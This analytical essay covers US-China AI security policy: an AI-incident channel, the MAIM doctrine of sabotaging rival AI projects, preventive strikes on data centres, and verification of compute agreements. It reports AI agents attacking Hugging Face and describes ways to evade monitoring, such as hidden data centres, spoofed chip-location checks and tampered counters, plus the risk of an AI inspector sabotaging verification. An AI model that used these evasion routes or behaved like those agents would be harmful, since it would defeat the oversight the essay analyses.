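Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival will attack this week at 10 per cent. The rival would disable the government's warning network before 60 per cent of attacks, and the network has a 2 per cent chance of failing in any week for other reasons. If the network fails, the government's estimate rises to about 77 per cent, well above the strike threshold of 57 per cent in the earlier examples. If AI accidents raised that 2 per cent chance to 10 per cent, a network failure would raise the estimate only to about 42 per cent.

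Frequent accidents should make each network failure less alarming, but only if governments know how common accidents are. Companies and armed forces tend to keep their failures secret. Frequent accidents also help a real attacker, which can disable a network and hope that its victim suspects a fault.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a September 2026 summit in Washington, the United States and China announced that they would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called them "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the announcement gave no starting date. The announcement also left open which incidents would justify using the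 channel and what each side would have to disclose.

Progress since then has been slow. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither leader announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had set their next round of AI talks for 27 November, led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng.

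AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said after Shenzhen that both leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face or the access to Medicare, because neither was a military operation.

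A working channel could let a government ask its rival about an attack instead of guessing who was behind it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

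An early warning would be especially persuasive. Suppose a government whose companies had lost control of an agent would report it before the victim noticed in half of all cases, while a government that had ordered an attack would make the same report in only 5 per cent. A victim that had thought the two explanations equally likely would, after receiving such a report, put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 9 per cent. If attackers learned to send such warnings as cover, the warnings would lose their value.

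A denial after the victim has complained is much less convincing, because guilty and innocent governments would both send one. An innocent government might have to hand over logs that reveal how its most advanced models work, or how its intelligence agencies traced the intruder, to be believed. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. The two governments may also struggle to believe each other if they have used the channel only in emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before the first crisis.

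The channel also has only two members, so it would exclude both a third country that disguised its attack as a Chinese one and a victim such as Australia. A wider arrangement looks unlikely for now, since Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

A government also cannot report an incident it has not heard about. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. Until 20 July, American officials using the channel could not have told Beijing that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet worked that out.

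## The claimed right to disable a rival's AI project

Several American researchers argue that a state has the right to sabotage a rival's most advanced AI project before it succeeds, and that frightened governments will do so whether or not others approve. No government appears to have officially claimed this right, so rivals have no declared doctrine to react to. But a government that reads these arguments may wonder whether its rival agrees with them, and may start to protect its own project or prepare to retaliate.

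The best-known version is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

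### Why rivals would turn to sabotage

The argument starts from what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, says that such a state could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might even be able to destroy a nuclear-armed rival without suffering retaliation. It adds that an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

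The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which seems too small a gap to produce that kind of dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could widen suddenly through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would endanger even its allies. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the original paper's conclusion that other states' survival is threatened whether the leading state keeps control or loses it.

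The remaining premise is that AI projects are easy to damage. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* describes training clusters of more than 100,000 chips and single training runs that could soon need up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. Hendrycks and Khoja say buildings that large and hot are hard to put underground. They also describe security at most AI companies as lax and the supply of the best chips as so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

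A state that wanted to stop such a project could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then attack its computers more openly, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss this escalation ladder in advance. Limited sabotage would warn the rival that worse could follow and give it a chance to stop.

The 2025 paper also claims that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the argument as a forecast that great powers will forcibly prevent one another from racing to superintelligence. They have the motive and opportunity to do so, which supports the forecast, but deterrence exists only where governments hold back because they expect to be attacked. There is no public sign that fear of sabotage has limited what American or Chinese companies build.

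### Prevention under another name

Hendrycks and Khoja write about states "preemptively" sabotaging projects that look like imminent threats. By the distinction used for Osirak and the Six-Day War, this is prevention rather than pre-emption, because a rival training a model is not about to attack anyone. They call the threat "imminent" because they treat sole possession of superintelligence as itself a threat to other states' existence, and they argue that pursuing it could count as an act of war. Their argument resembles Oakley's reading of self-defence, in which a state may act when it is about to lose its last chance to do so.

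In September 2025 they compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which were also preventive. After the war of 2026, the example no longer suggests that preventive attacks settle a dispute.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, but the two work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
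|---|---|---|
| What the threat is meant to stop | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| When the threatened state acts | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What stays exposed | Both sides' cities | Both sides' AI projects |
| What has to survive | Forces for retaliation | The means of sabotage |

Under nuclear deterrence, a government that attacks nobody can keep everything it has, including its weapons, but under MAIM it can still lose its most valuable technology. Schelling wanted each side's missiles to be safe, whereas MAIM depends on each side's AI projects remaining vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to protect those projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation.

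Defenders of MAIM think it unfair to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They also argue that it can work without anyone identifying the saboteur, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back even if it could never learn who was responsible. That may be true of the first act of sabotage, but a developer that blames the wrong country may still retaliate against that country.

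### What *Superpowers and AGI* recommends

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, brought the idea of attacking data centres to a wider public. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The study assumes that AGI is near or already exists, without predicting whether it will arrive, and considers what the United States and China would do while both pursue it, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do.

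The paper makes nine recommendations. The one on intervention is for Washington to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The rest include talks with China and with allies, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and programmes to soften its effects on society.

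News sites focused on bombing. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, used the word "consider", but TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, read like an instruction. TechRadar also reported that the study treats AGI as inevitable, although the study explicitly avoids that assumption.

The headlines had some basis. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, Stokes discusses sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, then missiles and bombs as the final and "most dangerous" option. One passage refers to sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems", which suggests he was listing what any state that had fallen behind might do, including China as well as the United States.

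Stokes went further at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence would justify such action, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. That assessment would be a form of preparation, but far short of a policy of striking.

Guancha conceded that a think-tank report is not an American government decision, but said that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It also quoted an American critic, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight, who thought it extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might one day use them. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, called the talk of force "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, a founder of the think tank, had later worked in the White House,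 and warned that the study's ideas could also become official policy.

Guancha used the Chinese term for a preventive strike to describe the proposed attack, while Global Times called it a "preemptive strike", although the scenario involves no Chinese attack.

Neither article is a statement by the Chinese government, and neither threatens a first strike in return. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents, so the study evidently did not prevent diplomacy. But the reaction suggests that Chinese commentators treat an analyst's proposal as a clue to future American policy, much as Pakistani readers treated Menon's book as a clue to India's nuclear plans.

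### Enforcing a treaty by force

Others would use force to enforce an international ban on dangerous AI. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement. He named no enemy, and the ban would also apply to the states enforcing it.

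A treaty could make the threat of force less frightening. If it limited the computing power used in a training run, each government would know what it had to avoid, and inspectors could settle some disputes before anyone attacked. A state that accepted the limit would also know that its rivals were under the same limit. A state that never signed would get none of these benefits, and an attack on it would still be a preventive strike, though more countries would support it.

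The law offers little help when the violator is a superpower. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto a resolution authorising an attack on them. Members could agree in the treaty that others may disable forbidden projects on their territory. But a superpower that had decided to break the treaty would probably resist anyway, and the other members would have to choose between fighting a nuclear power and accepting the violation.

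Hendrycks and Khoja see the threat of sabotage as a first step toward treaties, because it gives governments a reason to negotiate inspections. A minimal form of MAIM needs no treaty, but they think verification and enforcement would make it more stable. They doubt that suspicious states would accept a halt without the means to detect and block violations.

### Data centres as targets in war

In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline. Armed forces evidently regard data centres as targets, and a large building at a known address is hard to protect against missiles and drones.

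Iran was already at war when it struck the sites, which belonged to a commercial cloud company. There is no sign that Iran wanted to stop anyone from training a powerful model. The strikes are therefore poor evidence that a government would start a war to stop an AI project.

The timing of an attack also matters more for an AI project than for a cloud service, because copies of a finished model could survive elsewhere. Those copies would also be easier to house, since answering users' queries takes about half the power of a training facility, according to the Modern War Institute.

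### When a preventive attack seems worthwhile

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), develops a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to the development of AGI. After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

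A simple calculation shows how such variables could interact. Let p be the probability that a rival's project will succeed and be used to dominate the threatened state, and L the loss if that happens. An attack reduces the probability by a fraction r and costs the attacker C, which includes any retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile when prL is greater than C, or when p exceeds

p* = C / (rL)

The threshold for disabling a rival's AI project depends on a state's guesses about a technology that does not yet exist and what its owner would do with it, whereas the strike threshold in earlier sections depends on the chance of being attacked soon.

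Suppose that L is 200 and that bombing a data centre would bring an expected loss of 60 but halve the danger. The state should bomb only if it puts p above 60 per cent. If the rival could rebuild quickly and the bombing reduced the danger by only a fifth, the threshold would be 150 per cent, so bombing would never be worthwhile. Secret sabotage that also reduced the danger by a fifth but brought an expected loss of only 10 would have a threshold of 25 per cent. If discovery could lead to war and this raised the expected loss to 30, the threshold would be 75 per cent.

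The probability p can also be small even when the technology looks promising. A government might think that a project has a 50 per cent chance of producing AGI, and that AGI would then have a 40 per cent chance of giving its owner dominance. That makes p only 20 per cent, too low to justify even the cheapest sabotage in this example. CNAS supports this kind of doubt, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military power, which might prove too expensive or fail.

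The calculation also suggests why a state might fight to keep a monopoly. Once it has AGI, it knows that the technology works, and it may have new weapons that would reduce its losses from attacking a rival. If those weapons cut its losses from the bombing from 60 to 30, the threshold would fall to 30 per cent. The nuclear precedent is evidence against this, since the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

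MAIM mainly describes how states that are behind would restrain the leader. If Burdette and Demelash are right, this may be the less dangerous case, because their finding implies that those states have more to fear from a leader that wants to remain alone in the lead.

### What the threatened state could do

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argued that a government expecting an attack on its AI project would lose about as much by stopping the project as it would from sabotage, since it loses the project either way. Suppose the project is worth 100 and the chance of sabotage is 60 per cent. A state that stops loses 100 for certain, while one that continues has an expected loss of 60. Stopping becomes attractive if an attack would also bring other losses of more than 67, or if the rival would stop too, leaving the state less exposed.

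Negotiation works best between states whose projects are about equally advanced and equally vulnerable. A government that expects to succeed next month has little reason to accept inspectors, and one that is far behind has little to offer in return. Each side also needs some assurance that its rival will not use the inspections to choose targets.

A small project is easier to hide than one that uses as much electricity as a city. Hiding works best if a government can do the work inside ordinary data centres. But if the rival discovers the project, it will take the secrecy as evidence of a bid for dominance.

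Spreading the project over several sites protects the model's weights much better than its training. If an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying each site it hits, a project at one site has a 20 per cent chance of surviving. If the state keeps copies of the weights at four sites, the chance that at least one copy survives is 59 per cent. But if training needs at least two of the four sites, the chance that it can continue is only 18 per cent, slightly worse than with a single site. Dispersal therefore helps most once the state has a finished model to copy.

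A state could instead harden its project with air defences, guards, stronger computer security and spare power supplies. This makes sense if the race will last long enough to justify the effort. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting everything would take considerable time and slow the developer down, which they count as a benefit of the threat. Better computer security also protects against thieves and criminals, so a government might want it regardless of MAIM.

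A threat of sabotage discourages a developer from rushing only if rushing makes an attack more likely. Otherwise, rushing helps because it leaves the rival less time to attack. For example, a project that needs 12 months and faces a 5 per cent risk of being disabled each month has a 54 per cent chance of finishing. If the developer skips safety tests and finishes in six months, the chance rises to 74 per cent. But if the rush alarms the rival and doubles the monthly risk to 10 per cent, the chance falls to 53 per cent, slightly lower than if the developer had not rushed.

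Participants in the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential* had to respond to a Chinese moonshot programme and to an American company that wanted government support. They also had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timetable and the company's request were true. When they discussed what was slowing AI companies down, they often favoured speeding them up with more investment and looser energy regulations. The exercise did not centre on a threat of sabotage, so it is better evidence about fear of falling behind than about fear of attack.

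The threatened state could also promise to retaliate against something else the attacker values, such as the attacker's own data centres. If this raised the loss from bombing in the earlier calculation from 60 to 90, the attacker's threshold would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. The threat works best against an attacker that expects to be identified and has as much to lose as the victim. It does little to stop a saboteur who thinks a training failure will pass for an accident.

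Finally, a government could attack the means of sabotage before anyone uses them. This option is the most relevant to whether a claimed right to strike makes rivals strike first. It is usually a poor choice, because bombing a rival's air bases does not remove hackers who are already inside a company's network. Suppose that an unprovoked attack on a nuclear-armed rival would do the attacker 200 units of harm, losing the AI project would do it 100, and striking first would prevent only 10 of those 100. The strike threshold is then 200/210, or about 95 per cent.

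The threshold is much lower for leaders who think the project will decide whether their country remains independent. If they put the loss from waiting at 300 and thought a first strike could halve it, the threshold would be 200/350, or 57 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest if the government expects an attack by bombs and missiles rather than hackers, thinks it can destroy those weapons, and believes the strongest claims about superintelligence. MAIM's premises encourage that last belief.

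### The critics and the replies

Critics say MAIM has no clear red line, meaning no act that would reliably bring sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is such a line. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but deny that deterrence needs precise limits. They point out that the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without saying exactly which ones would bring a nuclear response. Governments could clarify the line through talks.

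The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a government can easily avoid attacking another country's electricity supply, but a company that automates its research a little more each month may not know when it has crossed the line. If the line is vague, the threat either deters ordinary progress or has no effect because everyone has already crossed it.

David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if that left too little time. A rival might also fail to notice the recursion at all, and inspections would have to solve that problem too.

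Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined developer enough to make it give up. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even then, because limited attacks would show that other states were willing to go further and would make the developer spend money on protection instead of research. The two hope to delay the most dangerous projects for some years while governments build something more stable. Delay is valuable if governments use it that way, but if each attack gains only a few months and convinces the developer that it must win, its next attempt may be faster and better protected.

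The dispute over escalation is about what would happen without MAIM. Rehman and colleagues warn that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold adds that sudden advances could catch governments off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race to superintelligence. They believe frightened states would consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that agreed steps and inspections would make their behaviour more predictable. If they are right, abandoning MAIM would not remove the danger, but a public threat could still add to it.

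Claiming a right to disable a rival's AI project could make self-protection look sinister. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a developer hardens its project and ignores demands for openness, despite warnings and limited attacks, other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions". But a peaceful developer would also protect itself against people who had threatened to sabotage it.

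Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival wants dominance. If 90 per cent of states with that aim would harden their projects, compared with 10 per cent of peaceful states, then seeing the rival harden its project should raise the estimate to 79 per cent. If a threat of sabotage raises the share of peaceful states that harden their projects to 60 per cent, the same evidence should raise the estimate only to 39 per cent. A government that makes the threat but still interprets hardening as it did before will overestimate the chance that its rival wants dominance.

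Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence against it. They expect international norms to change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. Their reply is persuasive only if a government can tell a bid for dominance from a large commercial project, which is difficult because the same project may be both.

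### Assurance, restraint and resilience

A state could try to reassure its rivals instead of threatening them. Promises alone would probably achieve little, judging by how adversaries have received no-first-use pledges. Admitting inspectors, or leaving a project where others could disable it, would be more convincing because the state would be giving something up. A threat of sabotage also works only with some assurance, since a developer has no reason to stop if it expects to be attacked even after stopping.

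Restraint is easier when winning the race is dangerous in itself. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race as a series of games. When he adds cumulative risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology, states can cooperate to limit it under some conditions. A small example with invented payoffs shows how.

Suppose each of two states can race or hold back. A state that races alone gains 30 and the other loses 60. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each loses 15 on average.

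| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −60 |
| State races | 30 | −15 |

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Suppose that each state that races also creates a risk of disaster, which lowers each state's expected payoff by 40.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −100 |
| State races | −10 | −95 |

Each state now prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, but would still race against a rival that races. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, as with the fear of surprise attack, so inspections and regular talks could lead both states to hold back by changing what each expects. If the expected loss from disaster rose above 45, both would hold back even without inspections or talks. The result depends on governments believing in the risk, and a government that thinks its own engineers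 are unusually careful may not.

Another possibility is to prepare for the rival's success. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They want Washington to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as it can. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

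Resilience reduces L, the loss that a state expects if its rival gets AGI first. If it lowered L from 200 to 120 in the bombing example, the threshold for attacking would rise from 60 to 100 per cent, and the state would have no reason to attack when the rival's success was only probable. Resilience would make waiting safer, as survivable forces do in a nuclear crisis. The rival would also have less reason to fear sabotage, and so less need to rush its project or hide it.

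Resilience would be of little use if Hendrycks and Khoja's first premise is right, because no stockpile or air defence would help against a rival that could dominate everyone. If AGI arrives gradually and takes years to turn into military power, as CNAS thinks possible, states have time to become resilient and gain little from a preventive attack. But if one state could turn a lead of a few months into total dominance, its rivals might regard resilience as surrender and decide to strike while they still could.

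## Telling from outside how close a rival's AI project is

A state that claims a right to disable a rival's AI project "in time" has to know how far the project has come. It may attack a project that threatened nobody if it acts too early, or find that the rival already has the system the state feared if it waits too long. In the earlier calculation, bombing a data centre made sense only if the rival had a more than 60 per cent chance of succeeding and dominating, and a government has to estimate that chance from whatever it can observe.

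A country watching a rival's AI project also has to observe quickly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond permitted levels of AI. Rivals must detect the attempt and respond within that time. If they need five months to notice it and two more to prepare sabotage, a breakout that takes six months will succeed.

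### What is visible and what is not

Large data centres are hard to hide because their cooling equipment distinguishes them from warehouses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips researchers often use as a unit of computing power, so a cluster of 100,000 would draw about 100 megawatts.

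Sales records and company documents account for more chips than satellite images do. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, located the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI acknowledges, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much.

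It is harder still to tell what the chips are computing. A steady, heavy power demand could come from training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published estimate of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training. Nuclear inspectors had an easier task. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable test can detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm.

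Research on algorithms leaves the fewest traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers eventually need bigger trials, which are easier to notice.

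Satellites also can't detect when a rival crosses the proposed red line for sabotage, which is AI systems doing AI research without people. A data centre looks the same from above whether people or programs choose its experiments.

### The observability objection

MAIM, the proposed system of deterrence by sabotage, requires the United States and China to follow each other's AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they cannot do this well enough, for four reasons.

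Governments may misjudge how close a rival's AI project is if they watch only the obvious indicators, such as computing power, chips and data centres. Better algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data could matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. They learned of it at once because DeepSeek published the model, but they might have learned of a secret advance much later.

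In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also propose that spies follow the work of AI developers' scientists. They write that at most companies, a spy would need only an unpatched flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. Such espionage could reveal algorithms, but only while security stays that weak.

Progress may also be too fast to follow. AI Frontiers considers a breakthrough that takes days or even minutes, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. Barnett and Scher suggest that governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or chip factories, much as the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required navies to destroy ships. But a country with AI systems that can do AI research might break out quickly even with little computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems, and it would be hard to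 verify that a rival had done so.

At least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites, and more are doing so in Europe. Chinese companies are probably harder for spies to penetrate, though they publish many of their models. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspections to help once development becomes less centralised, but AI Frontiers objects to relying on tools that do not exist yet. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are fairly small, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

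Finally, spying can make the rivalry worse. An agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal its methods, and the rival may plant false information to seem further behind than it is. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rival AI projects anyway. Barnett and Scher argue that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and carry out sabotage.

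A government that has committed itself to sabotage is more likely to act on a mistaken estimate of a rival's progress than one that has not. This holds even if the race itself causes both the poor visibility and the risk of escalation, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue.

### How often a flagged project is a real threat

Suppose that 1 AI project in 20 is near a decisive breakthrough, and that a government has an indicator that flags 90 per cent of these projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Out of 2,000 projects, 100 are near a breakthrough, and the indicator flags 90 of them. It also flags 190 of the remaining 1,900. Only 90 of the 280 flagged projects, or 32 per cent, are near a breakthrough.

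A government that struck every flagged project would therefore be wrong about two times in three. The table compares this indicator with a stricter rule, which requires two independent indicators of the same quality to agree, and a looser one, which flags 98 per cent of near projects but also 30 per cent of the rest.

| Rule for flagging a project | Near projects flagged (of 100) | Other projects flagged (of 1,900) | Share of flagged projects that are near |
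|---|---|---|---|
| Two indicators agree | 81 | 19 | 81% |
| One indicator | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| One looser indicator | 98 | 570 | 15% |

The stricter rule prevents most wrong strikes but misses 19 dangerous projects instead of 10. A second indicator drawn from the same satellite images would add little, because it could repeat the first one's errors.

A government that is very afraid of missing a dangerous project will prefer the looser rule, which catches eight more near projects than the single indicator but wrongly flags 380 more. In the bombing example, the threshold for attacking was 60 per cent when the loss from a rival's dominance was 200, so a 32 per cent chance would not justify an attack even if every near project led to dominance. But if leaders put the loss at 1,000, the threshold falls to 12 per cent, and they would attack even on the looser rule.

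The same fear is a reason to act earlier, when fewer projects are near success. If 1 project in 100 is near success, only 8 per cent of the projects the original indicator flags are. These figures are hypothetical, and governments have no reliable ones to replace them, because they cannot test an indicator of a decisive breakthrough until somebody has made one.

The owner of a harmless project is also in danger. If a rival checks the project every three months, with an independent 10 per cent chance each time of wrongly flagging it as a threat, the chance of at least one wrong flag within two years is 57 per cent. The owner may then fear an unprovoked attack. AI Frontiers warns of a spiral of mutual fear like the one Schelling analysed. Striking first would rarely save an owner's project, but wrong flags give owners more reason to consider it.

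### Methods of verification

Governments could make fewer errors in judging each other's AI projects by letting each other check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent checks each had a 70 per cent chance of catching a secret training run, the run would escape all three only about 3 per cent of the time. But if each check also had a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, an innocent chip owner would face at least one false alarm about 27 per cent of the time.

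A chip registry would record each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, which would show when chips had gone missing. It is practical because few companies can make these chips or the equipment for them. Only one firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Smugglers could still divert chips in transit, and a registry that starts now would not find chips already in unknown hands. Ansari rates registries as feasible in the near term.

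Location checks would show whether a registered chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the challenge and reply take four milliseconds in total, the chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could cheat by having another device answer from the declared location. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports that the method has worked in demonstrations on H100s, and Ansari also considers the software version nearly ready.

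American legislators want such checks to stop chips being smuggled to China. The Chip Security Act would require them for advanced AI chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), posted by the Office of Senator Banks, said the bill might go into the Senate's annual defence bill. The checks would help Washington find American chips, but would not show what the chips were computing or give Beijing any information about American projects.

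Meters built into chips could count calculations and so reveal a training run larger than its owner had declared. The H100 chip already has counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, according to an estimate that Ansari cites. A government with a specialised laboratory could still defeat the meter on a single chip, though doing this to thousands would be impractical. Planting a hidden flaw at the factory might work better for such a government, and China might suspect such a flaw in any American-designed chip.

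Monitoring devices outside the chips avoid some of this distrust, because both sides could examine them and fit them to existing hardware. Inspectors could compare the traffic these devices record with what the owner had declared, or rerun part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trusted. They could also use power readings to estimate the total work done, and ask about any part the owner had not declared. An owner might cheat with code that passes the rerun but hides its real purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for recording a cluster's traffic, but the design is still schematic. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get around both chip-based and external monitoring until the technology improves substantially.

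Human inspectors can already count chips, examine buildings and interview staff, and the treaty banning chemical weapons offers a model for short-notice inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous verification at declared clusters and require owners to switch off chips whose use nobody could adequately verify. But inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. They would need whistleblowers or intelligence to find the rest, and a secret project with a small, loyal staff might produce neither.

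A government might hide a data centre underground or underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater data centre could run the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, but would be so expensive that only concealment would justify building it. Satellites would probably reveal the construction, but the finished site would be much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, the search for hidden computers will be the first part of verification to fail.

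### AI inspectors that give only a verdict

Companies and governments would be reluctant to let a rival's experts read their code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could examine code and commands at the site and then report only whether the project complied with the agreement. Unlike a human inspector, it need not leave with the project's secrets. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible".

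An AI inspector could detect a forbidden training method even if its power use looked normal. The project's owner might evade the inspector by withholding code or tricking it into approving a violation. Scher adds that outsiders would have to confirm that every required review took place, and that the AI was competent and not trying to sabotage verification. Companies already use AI to review code for bugs, but adapting it to catch a government trying to cheat would be much harder.

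A verdict can confirm that a project obeys an agreed rule, such as a ban on AI research done without people. But a frightened government also wants to know how soon the project could break out if its owner abandoned the rule, and the verdict does not show that.

### Information that reassures can also guide an attack

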